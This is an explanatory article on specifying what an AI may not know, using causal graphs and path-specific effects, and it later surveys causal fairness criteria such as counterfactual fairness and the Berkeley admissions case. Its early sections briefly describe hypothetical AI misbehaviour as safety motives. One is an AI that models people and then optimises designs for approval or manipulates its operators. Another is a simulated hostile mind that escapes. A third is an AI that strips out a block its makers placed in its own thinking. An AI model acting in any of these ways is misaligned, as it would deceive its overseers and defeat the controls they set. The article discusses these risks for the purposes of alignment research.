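# Specifying what an AI may not know by blocking causal pathways

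## What does it mean to forbid an AI from knowing something?

An epistemic exclusion stops an AI from modelling, or wanting to model, some part of reality. The part can be physical, such as the inside of a room, or mathematical, such as whether a certain number is prime. A weaker version lets the AI model the thing, but only crudely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, proposed the idea as a safety measure and illustrated its difficulty with an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. This is hard because most facts are connected to many others. The electricity bill and the parcels at the door both depend partly on the basement, so an AI that gets better by predicting them will tend to build something that works as a model of the basement without being labelled as one.

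The same problem arises in arithmetic. A program that must never learn whether 333 is prime would have to avoid adding up its digits (they sum to 9, so 333 is divisible by 9), and it is unclear what the program should do if asked to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. When Yudkowsky wrote about this, nobody had worked out how to build an exclusion that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep. He acknowledged that a real exclusion always has some practical purpose, and that an exclusion that lets some information through may still serve it.

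### Why anyone would want an exclusion

Most of the argument has been about models of humans. The main design sketch is *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. It describes an AI that may not model minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows, but may become extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. Such an AI would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model any of the many things on Earth that humans partly affect.

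*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the fullest case for caution about giving AI models of people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and people inspect the design before they build it. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has such a model, its search can settle on whatever wins approval, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the more information the AI's outputs share with the human judgement used to audit them, the less independent the audit is. They also worry that a small design error could turn a system that understands its operators' psychology into one that manipulates them, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, a harm that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime.

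Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that the ban would rule out useful oversight. When people check an AI's reasoning as well as its output, the AI learns about them because it has to learn what satisfies them. He also doubted that an AI could be very useful without a lot of information about what people want. Garrabrant conceded that oversight and ignorance carry different risks and thought both worth exploring. By 2021 his main argument had become that an observer could more easily tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. This is the best reason to prefer a blunt ban, because any rule that permits some uses of a fact and forbids others needs someone or something to tell the uses apart. Developers have mostly done the opposite of imposing such a ban, since today's leading AI systems learn from text that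 people wrote, which Kumar and Garrabrant expected to produce models of people by default.

A stranger motive is to keep an AI from thinking about distant alien minds. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* warns that an AI which reasons in detail about powerful aliens might simulate a hostile one that then escapes, or might yield to blackmail from a mind it has only imagined. No known task for a limited AI requires thinking about aliens, so the entry proposes building one that doesn't. Excluding aliens might also be easier than excluding humans, because no aliens are visible and few other predictions would suffer. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment preserved in *distant SIs*, a copy of the entry, that researchers should demand a higher standard of proof before they advance concerns that sound crazy. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind an AI with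 great computing power and deliberately limited goals, which might contain something smaller that was unlimited and hostile.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* raises a more damaging objection. An AI that finds a blank spot in its own thinking has to work out whether its makers put it there to protect it from hostile minds, or whether a hostile mind put it there and is posing as its makers. To find out, the AI has to remove the block, and then the exclusion protects nobody. By its own account, the paper presents only one imagined scenario, but the scenario identifies a weakness in rules that prevent an AI from thinking about something. A rule that constrains only what the AI does with a fact avoids this problem because it leaves no gap in the AI's thinking.

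Work on fairness already has rules of that other kind, usually to exclude a protected attribute such as race or gender. The concern there is that the attribute changes a decision, such as whom to hire, not that the model contains a simulated mind. Early definitions treated all such influence as unfair, which Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, thought too sweeping. In the standard example, university admissions, women are rejected more often partly because they apply to more competitive departments. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, pointed out that gender's influence through department choice could count as fair or unfair depending on the context.

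### Three demands in one phrase

"The AI may not know K" can express at least three different demands, and the motives above call for different ones.

- **No representation.** Nothing inside the system encodes K. Mind crime calls for this, because there the harm lies in the computation itself, whatever the AI does afterwards.
- **No inference.** Nobody could work out K from everything the system holds, meaning its inputs, memory and learned parameters. In probability terms, what it holds is independent of K. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits leans this way.
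- **No influence.** K makes no difference to what the system does. Fairness rules mostly ask for this.

A system can contain no representation of a fact and still be able to infer it. For example, a program that has never stored "333 is not prime" can work it out by adding the digits. A ban on inference is therefore stricter than a ban on representation. If what the system holds is independent of K, then K cannot influence its outputs either, barring unlikely cancellations. The converse does not hold, because a clerk can read a file and then decide the case without regard to it. It is a separate question whether an AI that disregards a fact in this way is ignorant of it in any useful sense.

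One advantage of demanding no influence is that causal models can state the demand precisely, but only for facts that could have been otherwise. We can ask what an assistant would have done if the basement had been empty, but it makes little sense to ask what it would have done if 333 had been prime. Causal inference therefore offers little help with forbidding knowledge of mathematical facts.

### A household assistant and a basement

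Suppose an assistant runs a house, and its owner says it must not act on what the basement contains, except to raise a fire alarm. The contents of the basement are the excluded fact, K. To keep things simple, let K = 1 if the owner stores solvents there and K = 0 if not. The assistant has no camera in the basement, but it has a smoke sensor, S, at the top of the basement stairs and the household's delivery records, D. Its output, Y, depends on S and D.

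K can affect Y in two ways. Solvents can catch fire and set off the sensor, and the owner wants to allow this pathway (K → S → Y). Solvent orders also appear in the delivery records, and the owner forbids this pathway (K → D → Y) so that the assistant doesn't offer more paint thinner in front of guests.

The obvious rule, that the assistant may not take K as an input, has no effect here because K was never an input. The assistant does have D, which is a proxy, a variable that carries information about the excluded fact and can stand in for it. Suppose half of all such households store solvents and the records are right nine times in ten. An assistant that sees solvent orders can then be 90% sure that the basement contains solvents.

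Banning proxies too, the natural fix, makes the rule forbid too much. Without the delivery records, the assistant no longer knows when to expect a parcel, which has nothing to do with solvents. The smoke sensor also has to go, because an alarm is evidence about the basement, and removing it prevents the one use of K that the owner asked for. Yudkowsky later described a different fix, "epistemic whitelisting", under which an AI works out only what its task requires. It appears in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a list of design principles that he wrote for a fiction project, as he explains in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. With a whitelist, the designer doesn't have to list every forbidden topic. But it doesn't fix the basement rule, because the task requires both the sensor and the records, and the assistant would learn K from them.

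### Drawing the example as a causal graph

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, who use such models to analyse AI agents, list four ingredients: background variables from outside the model, the variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background. For the house, let the background variables be F (a fire starts among any solvents in the basement), T (somebody burns toast in the kitchen, which also sets off the sensor) and R (the delivery records are wrong), along with whatever led the owner to choose K. The equations might be:

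- S = 1 if K = 1 and F = 1, or if T = 1. Otherwise S = 0.
- D = K if R = 0. Otherwise D = 1 − K.
- Y = "alarm" if S = 1, "offer thinner" if S = 0 and D = 1, and "silence" otherwise.

The graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines a path as any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point, and a directed path as one whose arrows all point the same way. Two directed paths lead from K to Y, one through S and one through D. The ban on K as an input changed nothing because no arrow goes directly from K to Y.

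Two variables can also be linked with no directed path between them. Suppose the owner restores furniture. This hobby, H, is a common cause of the solvents in the basement, K, and the videos the owner watches upstairs, W (K ← H → W). The videos are a proxy for the solvents, but removing the solvents from the house would not change what the owner watches. A rule that forbids only pathways leading out of K therefore permits the assistant to act on W. The causal definitions of fairness catalogued in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) have the same gap. They allow links of this kind between race and a hiring decision because such links are not effects of race.

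The graph also shows which variables carry information about which others, by a test called d-separation. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, define it path by path. Let Z be the set of variables whose values somebody already knows. Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

- The path runs through some variable M in Z as a chain (→ M →) or a fork (← M →).
- The path runs through some M as a collision (→ M ←), and Z contains neither M nor anything downstream of M.

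If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, so someone who already knows Z learns nothing more about either variable by observing the other. Blocking in this sense limits what an observer could learn but does not interrupt any causal mechanism.

In the house example, S and D d-separate K from Y, because both paths are chains and Z contains the middle node of each. Someone who has already read the sensor and the records learns nothing more about the basement by watching the assistant. Before that, both paths are open, and the assistant's output reveals something about the basement.

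Collisions are less intuitive. Normally, whether anybody is burning toast is unrelated to what is in the basement. That changes when the alarm goes off. If fires and burnt toast each have a 1% chance, the alarm alone raises the probability of solvents in the basement from one half to about two thirds. If the assistant then learns that nobody has been near the toaster, the probability rises to 1. A designer who removes proxies one at a time will miss combinations like this one.

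D-separation can state the ban on inference exactly. The graph should d-separate K from everything the assistant holds when the conditioning set Z is empty. Any smoke sensor that responds to fires among the solvents fails this test, so by making an exception for fire, the owner has already ruled out complete ignorance of K.

Stating the demand for no influence requires interventions. An intervention on K replaces K's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation alone, as if somebody had carried solvents downstairs regardless of the owner's decision. The potential outcome Y(1) is what the output would be if K were set to 1, and Y(0) is what it would be if K were set to 0. The actual output equals the potential outcome for K's actual value. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, an introduction for researchers, stress that nobody can observe both potential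 outcomes for the same unit. Owning the software only partly removes this difficulty, because a designer can rerun the assistant on any inputs but needs the equations for S and D to work out which inputs the other value of K would have produced.

Suppose the records are right and nobody burns toast. If no fire starts, Y(1) is an offer of thinner and Y(0) is silence, and the owner objects to that difference. If a fire starts, Y(1) is an alarm and Y(0) is still silence, and the owner wants that difference. A rule that K must have no influence would require Y(1) = Y(0) in both cases, so it would also prevent the alarm.

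Sorting by output instead, so that K may affect alarms but not offers, happens to work for these equations but not in general. Suppose an assistant sounds the alarm at a fainter trace of smoke whenever the delivery records show solvents. Its output is still an alarm, but the alarm now depends partly on K → D → Y, which the owner ruled out. Comparing Y(1) with Y(0) does not reveal this dependence, because an intervention on K changes the sensor and the records together. Checking the owner's rule requires a path-specific effect, which is measured by a comparison in which the records behave as if K had one value while the sensor responds to another.

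## What is a path-specific effect, and how is a pathway blocked?

A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when a change in a cause travels only along chosen pathways. It is easiest to see with numbers, so let the house have simple linear equations. K is still 1 if the owner stores solvents and 0 if not. S is now the strength of the smoke reading, D is the number of solvent orders in the delivery records, and Y is a score for how insistently the assistant speaks up:

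- S = 2K + T
- D = 3K + R
- Y = S + 2D

T and R are independent noise from burnt toast and record-keeping errors, and each averages zero.

The total effect of moving K from 0 to 1 is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 8 in every household because the noise cancels. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* shows that in a linear model, the effect along one pathway is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the effect along several pathways is the sum of those products. Here the allowed pathway runs through the smoke sensor. The smoke reading goes up by 2 and each unit adds 1 to the score, so this pathway contributes 2 × 1 = 2. The forbidden pathway runs through the records, which go up by 3 orders. Each order adds 2 to the score, so this pathway contributes 3 × 2 = 6.

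The total effect can be 0 even while the assistant acts on the records, as it would be if Y were 3S − 2D. A well-known example from medicine is the contraceptive pill, which may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots too. The pill could therefore have a harmful effect along one pathway and little or no effect overall.

### Holding a mediator still

One way to isolate a pathway is to hold the mediators on the other pathways fixed. Y(k, d) is the output when somebody sets K to k and D to d. The controlled direct effect is Y(1, d) − Y(0, d), the effect of K while D stays at d in every household. In the house, this effect is 2 for every d. "Direct" here only means "not through D", so the effect includes the pathway through the smoke sensor.

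The choice of d matters when the pathways interact. In an example from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no effect if aspirin is held at zero, but it works if aspirin is held at a full dose.

Holding D at one number also removes too much. Suppose the records list a neighbour's solvent order, which has nothing to do with the basement. Setting D to 0 would delete that order as well, but the owner objects only to the part of D that comes from K.

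The natural direct effect, Y(1, D(0)) − Y(0), avoids both problems because each household keeps the records it would have had with an empty basement. For Pearl's patient this effect is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin. The natural indirect effect, Y(0, D(1)) − Y(0), is the change in outcome when the records change as if the solvents had arrived but K stays at 0 for every other purpose. In the house, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 6.

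The indirect effect has no controlled version, because a direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed. Pearl suggested using the natural indirect effect to predict how much gender would still influence hiring if a law stopped employers from finding out an applicant's gender. Gender could then affect hiring only indirectly, for instance through qualifications.

### The general definition

An expression such as Y(1, D(0)) is a nested counterfactual, because it has one hypothetical value inside another. Pearl used the same idea to define the effect along any set of pathways:

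1. Choose which arrows to keep and block the others.
2. Choose a baseline value k\* for the cause.
3. In each equation, replace every input that arrives along a blocked arrow with the value its source would have had if K had been k\*. Leave the other inputs and the noise alone.
4. In this altered model, compute the total effect of moving K from k\* to k. This is the path-specific effect.

Suppose a variable has the equation V = f(P, Q, U), where P stands for its causes along kept arrows, Q for its causes along blocked arrows and U for its noise. Blocking changes the equation to V = f(P, Q(k\*), U), where Q(k\*) is the value Q would have had for a given household under the baseline k\*. This value can differ between households, so no variable has to be held at the same constant for the whole population.

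Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give a recursive rule for writing out the nested counterfactual. Let V[k, k\*] be the value of V when K counts as k along the kept arrows and as k\* along the blocked ones. Then:

- K[k, k\*] = k.
- For every other variable, V[k, k\*] = f(P[k, k\*], Q(k\*), U).

We apply the rule by starting at the output and working backwards. In the house example, suppose we keep both arrows on K → S → Y and block D → Y. The output is then Y(S[1, 0], D(0)). The only cause of S is K, and we kept the arrow from K to S, so S[1, 0] is S(1). The blocked output is therefore Y(S(1), D(0)), the assistant's response to the smoke reading of a house with solvents and the delivery records the same house would have without them.

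If a household stores solvents, burnt toast adds 0.5 to the smoke reading, and the records include one order that belongs to a neighbour, then S = 2.5 and D = 4.

| | Smoke reading | Orders in the records | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents, nothing blocked: Y(1) | 2.5 | 4 | 10.5 |
| Forbidden pathway blocked: Y(S(1), D(0)) | 2.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| No solvents: Y(0) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The allowed effect is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 and the forbidden effect is 10.5 − 4.5 = 6. The neighbour's order still counts, so when the arrow from D to Y is blocked, the assistant still reads the records, but it reads them as they would have been.

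Stated exactly, the owner's rule is that the output in every household must equal Y(S(K), D(0)), where K takes its actual value in S and its baseline value, 0, in D.

### Choosing the baseline and the variables

The definition needs a baseline value, which the designer has to choose because the equations don't determine it. Suppose the designer chooses 1 instead of 0. K still has no influence through the records, and its effect through the smoke sensor is still 2. But the assistant now behaves as if every house had a history of solvent orders, which adds 6 to every house's score, and it will offer thinner to people who have never owned any. For this owner 0 is clearly better, but neither value is an obvious default for an attribute like gender.

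The baseline matters even more when pathways interact. Suppose the assistant takes smoke more seriously if the records show solvents, so that Y = S + 2D + S × D. Ignoring noise, an empty basement gives a score of 0 and a basement with solvents gives 2 + 6 + 6 = 14. With a baseline of 0, the allowed pathway raises the score from 0 to 2. With a baseline of 1, it raises the score from 6 to 14, an effect of 8. The extra 6 comes from the S × D term, which neither pathway produces alone. An owner who cares about fires might want the larger response, but getting it requires treating every house as one that stores solvents.

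In *Path-Specific Effects*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger calls the first of these measurements a sufficient effect, which is what one pathway would add on its own, starting from the default. He calls the second a necessary effect, which is what would be lost by removing one pathway when both are active. The total effect is the sufficient effect of one pathway plus the necessary effect of the other, here 2 + 12 or 6 + 8. Weinberger concludes that when pathways interact, it is misleading to speak of dividing the total effect between them. He prefers to say that a path-specific effect describes how a pathway would transmit a particular change if the other pathways did not transmit it.

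The result also depends on which variables the designer puts in the model. So far D has been a single variable, but real delivery records list both what is coming and when. If D covers both, blocking it hides the delivery times of solvent parcels as well as their contents. If the model has separate variables for contents and delivery times, the designer can block the contents and keep the times. The choice of variables also affects which effects count as direct. If the designer leaves the smoke sensor out of the graph, the pathway through it becomes a direct arrow from K to Y.

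### Blocking one arrow in the middle of a graph

The forbidden influence can start at a variable other than the excluded fact. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may get antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. In the paper's causal graph, AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers each have an arrow to survival, while headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

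If researchers suspect that antibiotics and AZT interact badly, they can block the arrow from antibiotics to survival and compare the remaining effect of AZT with its total effect. The nested counterfactual is the survival of a patient who takes AZT, with whatever pneumonia and painkiller use result from it, but who receives the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. This differs from withholding antibiotics, because some patients would have needed them even without AZT.

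Avin and colleagues also show when a designer can move or remove a block without changing the effect. If all the arrows out of a variable are blocked, the designer can block the arrows into it instead. A block is redundant if every route from the cause to it already passes through another block. In the house, D has only one arrow out, so blocking K → D has the same effect as blocking D → Y.

In the AZT graph, a block on the arrow from painkillers to survival can move back to the arrow from AZT to headaches, because headaches and painkillers have no other effects. A block on the arrow from antibiotics to survival can move back only as far as the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly, along an arrow that has to stay open. Pneumonia therefore has to take its value with AZT for the direct arrow and, at the same time, its value without AZT for the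 arrow to antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, and even complete experimental data would not generally be enough to compute the effect. The effect is still defined, since anyone who knew all the equations could calculate it.

### Worlds that no experiment can produce

Most people do not know all the equations, and nested counterfactuals are hard to check. S(1) and D(0) belong to different hypothetical worlds, so nobody can observe both for the same household. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, stress that no experimental or observational study can measure an outcome that combines two such worlds, so an analyst has to assume how the two worlds are related. In the house example, D(0) is the actual D minus 3K only because the model assumes that the record-keeping errors would have been the same without the solvents.

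Robins and colleagues show how such an assumption can fail unnoticed. They imagine two studies of ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness. In the first, researchers assign the drug at random and provide a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. In the second, people decide for themselves whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. They ask how well people would see if the clinic were available and people still chose for themselves.

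People who readily accept medical care would be more likely both to take the drug and to use the clinic. Neither study reveals this connection, because the trial assigns the drug at random and there is no clinic outside the trial. The usual formula for combining the two studies assumes no such connection exists, so it can give the wrong answer. An experiment that randomised both trial membership and the drug would not reveal the problem either.

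### Splitting the cause into parts

A different experiment would find the effect by giving people outside the trial access to the clinic and letting them choose the drug for themselves. This works because being in the trial combined two things, random assignment to the drug and access to a clinic, and researchers could provide one without the other. Robins and colleagues build their interventionist account on this idea, replacing the nested counterfactual with an ordinary experiment on separate parts of the cause.

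The main example is smoking. In existing data, smokers get both nicotine and the other substances in cigarettes, and non-smokers get neither. A nicotine-free cigarette would separate the two. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances do not affect blood pressure. Then people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes have the outcome that the nested counterfactual describes, that of a smoker with a non-smoker's blood pressure. A trial of the new cigarettes could therefore disprove a prediction of this outcome made from existing data.

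The basement can be split in the same way. "The owner stores solvents" combines having solvents in the house with having ordered them for delivery. An owner who buys solvents in a shop with cash has them in the house without having ordered them. If shop-bought solvents burn like any others and leave no trace in the delivery records, this household's smoke reading is S(1) and its records are D(0). The assistant's output for this household is then the blocked output, obtained without combining two worlds. A designer could put the assistant in some houses like this and check whether its average score is 2 higher than in houses without solvents, as the model predicts.

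This makes a specification much easier to test and gives people who know the subject concrete claims to debate. An engineer who would struggle to say whether two counterfactual variables are independent can still say whether cash purchases leave traces in the records.

Drawing a separate part of K for each arrow out of K means little, however, unless somebody could change one part without changing the others. For an attribute like race, it may be unclear what the parts would be. Splitting the cause also cannot reproduce the block in the AZT example. Even if chemists could separate the part of AZT that causes pneumonia, a patient would either have that pneumonia or not, and the same pneumonia would affect both survival and antibiotic use.

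### Sending different information along one route

Another approach leaves the cause alone and changes what travels along the arrows. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) treats arrows as physical channels, like wires between electronic devices. Removing an arrow means cutting the wire and feeding the receiving end a random draw from the source's usual distribution.

*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) uses this picture to define interventions on whole pathways. It separates each equation into the information that arrives along its arrows and the processing of that information. A path intervention sends a chosen value of the cause along one route while everything off the route behaves as it actually does. To block the forbidden pathway in the house example, we send "K = 0" along K → D → Y. The assistant then receives the actual smoke reading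 and newly generated records for a house without solvents.

Gong and Zhu's definition differs from Pearl's mainly in that it draws new noise for the new records. In the household with the neighbour's order, Pearl's definition keeps that order and gives an output of 4.5. Gong and Zhu's definition replaces it with a fresh draw of the record-keeping errors, so the output varies around 2.5. Averaged over all households, the two definitions agree in this linear model, but only Pearl's describes what this household's records would have contained.

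Without that link to the individual, pneumonia in the AZT example no longer has to take two values at once, because the pneumonia that determines the antibiotics is drawn separately from the patient's own. Gong and Zhu can therefore compute the effect from data even when there is a recanting witness, provided that the graph is right and there are no unobserved common causes. But they do this by changing the question, and their method still does not show what would have happened to the same patient.

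Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, develops a version in which the blocked arrows carry noise instead of a fixed baseline. The noise is a random draw of the cause from people with similar background characteristics, which avoids having to justify a particular baseline. Díaz proves that the measure for a pathway is zero whenever no mechanism operates along it, and points out that some popular alternatives lack this property. Noise would be an odd rule for the assistant, though. If half of all households store solvents, the assistant would treat each household as a solvent buyer with probability one half, even those that have never had any.

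Díaz presents these measures as descriptions of existing causal relations, which are not enough by themselves to determine what anyone should do. The measures suit causes that nobody can change, and they are modelled on audit studies. In one well-known type of audit study, researchers send employers CVs that differ only in a name that suggests the applicant's race. This changes what the employer learns without changing the applicant.

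The designer of a household assistant can similarly change the records that reach the software without changing anything in the basement. An audit study needs only a believable CV, but Pearl's version of the owner's rule requires the records this household would have had without solvents. To produce them, the designer has to know how the solvents affected the actual records.

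## Which pathways do fairness criteria forbid, and on what grounds?

The standard admissions example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44.3% of male graduate applicants but only 34.6% of female applicants in the autumn of 1973. Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more of the women applied to the most selective departments. In a causal graph, gender can affect admission directly (gender → admission) or through the choice of department (gender → department → admission). The owner of the basement could announce which pathway to block, but fairness researchers have had to argue about whether to forbid the department pathway, and they disagree.

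### From a total ban to chosen pathways

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, forbade every pathway. Let A be the protected attribute, X everything else on record about a person, and Ŷ the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe the same person, not a woman and a man with similar records. We find the right-hand side by inferring the person's background variables from their record, changing the attribute, and recomputing everything the attribute affects.

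Suppose a university's English department admits 25% of applicants and its chemistry department 60%, regardless of gender. A woman applies to English. According to the causal model, a man with her background would have had a 40% chance of choosing chemistry and would otherwise have chosen English. Her chance of admission is 25%, but if she had been a man, it would have been 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 60% = 39%. The university therefore violates counterfactual fairness even though neither department looks at gender.

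Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Sometimes few or no recorded variables qualify. In their main example, which predicts law students' grades, they judged that race and sex affected every recorded score, so they had to infer an unobserved variable that they called knowledge.

Deleting the attribute from the inputs can even cause unfairness. In another of their examples, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers of any race also prefer red cars, and they do have more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges that race. Suppose the preference for red is αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that knows both race and the preference can subtract αA, recover U and charge for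 aggressiveness alone.

Chiappa and Gillam had this definition in mind when they called a total ban too sweeping, but Kusner and colleagues had already allowed for exceptions in a supplement. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if gender affects admission only through department choice, we could stop treating gender as a protected attribute. If gender also affects admission directly, they suggest holding the department at its actual value and testing the remaining effect.

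*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) makes such exceptions part of its definition of discrimination. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if some directed path reaches it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable. The rule therefore forbids only the direct arrow if department choice is resolving, but every directed path from the attribute to the decision if no variable is.

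Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every pathway is suspect until somebody justifies it. Under their benevolent viewpoint, every pathway is acceptable unless it passes through a variable the analyst has labelled a proxy, such as the applicant's name. Their proxies are always effects of the attribute, although a proxy in the wider sense may merely share a cause with it. A decision is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to different values never changes the distribution of decisions. An auditor can test this by changing the name on a form, as in the CV studies.

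The two viewpoints disagree about any unlabelled variable. If an application form asks about hobbies, and gender influences hobbies, the sceptic's rule forbids using them and the benevolent rule permits it.

Even when people agree on the labels, they need the causal graph to decide a case. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this by constructing two worlds with identical statistics. In one, the attribute A influences a resolving variable X₁, which alone determines the outcome, so the best prediction is X₁. In the other, the best prediction is A + X₂, where X₂ is a non-resolving variable, and X₁ equals that sum. The predictions match, but only the second world contains unresolved discrimination.

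Path-specific effects made it possible to measure discrimination. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, define direct discrimination as the effect along the direct arrow, and indirect discrimination as the effect along all pathways through "redlining attributes", variables whose use in the decision nobody can objectively justify. The name comes from lenders who used postcodes in a way that disadvantaged racial groups. Either effect counts as discrimination if it exceeds a threshold. Their example is 5 percentage points, for which they cite British legislation of 1975.

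The gap between men's and women's admission rates at Berkeley was 9.7 points. If departments treat men and women alike and nothing influences both gender and admission, the whole gap comes through department choice. Using the same data and equations, an analyst will then find indirect discrimination at almost twice the threshold if they list department choice as a redlining attribute, and none if they don't.

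A mediator can also carry both allowed and forbidden influence. Loftus and colleagues extend the Berkeley case by adding a source of funding that depends on both gender and department. If we allow department choice to influence funding but forbid gender's direct influence on it, a rule that discards every variable that carries forbidden influence would discard funding. Under *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along only the unfair pathways. For a woman in this example, the comparison keeps her actual department and gives her the funding that a man with her background would have had in that department. The owner's rule for the basement has the same form, with delivery records in place of funding.

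### One definition with two settings

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *PC-Fairness* that most of these criteria are special cases of one definition. An analyst chooses a set of pathways π and a set of facts o about the people in question. The path-specific counterfactual effect is the path-specific effect along π on the probability of a favourable decision, calculated only for people who fit o. The decision is fair if this effect is zero, or no larger than a chosen tolerance. Changing π or o changes the question the analyst is asking about Berkeley.

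| Question | Pathways (π) | Facts taken as given (o) |
|---|---|---|
| Does gender affect the overall admission rate? | All | None |
| Does it do so other than through department choice? | Direct arrow | None |
| Does it do so among applicants to history? | Direct arrow | Department |
| Would this woman's chances have differed if she had been a man? | All | Everything on her record |
| Would they have differed because of department choice alone? | Through department | Everything on her record |

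The fourth question is counterfactual fairness. The last concerns indirect discrimination against an individual, which, according to Wu and colleagues, nobody had studied before.

The choice of facts matters because averages can hide large effects. Loftus and colleagues give an example in which half of all people would get a favourable decision only with one value of the attribute, and the other half only with the other value. The attribute decides every case, but its average effect is zero. An assistant could similarly use the delivery records to speak up more in some houses and less in others, with no change on average. A zero average effect is not enough for an individual owner, who needs the rule to hold in his own house.

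### Is the department pathway fair?

The usual defence of the department pathway is that applicants choose their departments. Kusner and colleagues wrote that free will overrides whatever cultural conditions led to the difference. A year later, the same four researchers said this was a judgement call, though one that many analysts would accept. They pointed to the original 1975 study's conclusion that women at Berkeley were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. Applicants have some control over where they apply, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the shortage of role models.

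This dispute follows a division in political philosophy. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes a family of theories that start from equality and accept inequalities that result from people's responsible choices. One branch, luck egalitarianism, adds that society should limit inequalities due to brute luck. People will tend to allow the pathway through department choice if they hold applicants responsible for that choice, and to forbid it if they attribute the choice to upbringing and regard upbringing as luck. A causal model can include upbringing as a variable but cannot determine how responsible the applicant is for the choice.

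Whether a pathway is fair also depends on whose conduct is being judged. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* suggests that rejecting more women because of department choice could be fair on the college's part, but unfair on society's part if women avoid some departments because other people discourage them. It adds that the pathway would also be unfair if the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer. In that case, the verdict depends on why the college set those rates, and neither the graph nor the equation for admission includes the reason. An analyst who had already labelled department choice a resolving variable would miss this unfairness.

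The same difficulty affects less famous examples. Zhang and colleagues treat the pathway race → income → loan as explainable because a bank can reasonably refuse a loan to someone with a low income. But they also say that some racial groups in the data tend to be underpaid. If employers underpay them because of race, the bank passes on an earlier injustice, much as Berkeley may have done.

The law distinguishes disparate treatment, which concerns how an organisation makes a decision, from disparate impact, which concerns the results. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) grounds both doctrines in structural causal models. This helps an auditor measure the right quantity, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular disparity is justified.

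### Do separate pathways exist?

All these criteria assume that there are separate pathways to judge. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny this for sex and race. Structural causal models rely on modularity, the assumption that each equation describes a mechanism that could change without altering the others. When we hold department choice fixed to find the direct effect of sex, we assume that sex keeps its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption is false because many supposed effects of sex, such as expectations about what men and women study, are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society.

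They explain the point with religion. Suppose a modeller draws an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass, but if all Catholics started attending Saturday services at a temple instead, modularity would imply that Catholicism was otherwise unchanged. That seems wrong, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Parts make up a whole at a single moment, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule, whereas a cause comes before its effect, as when a rock breaks a window.

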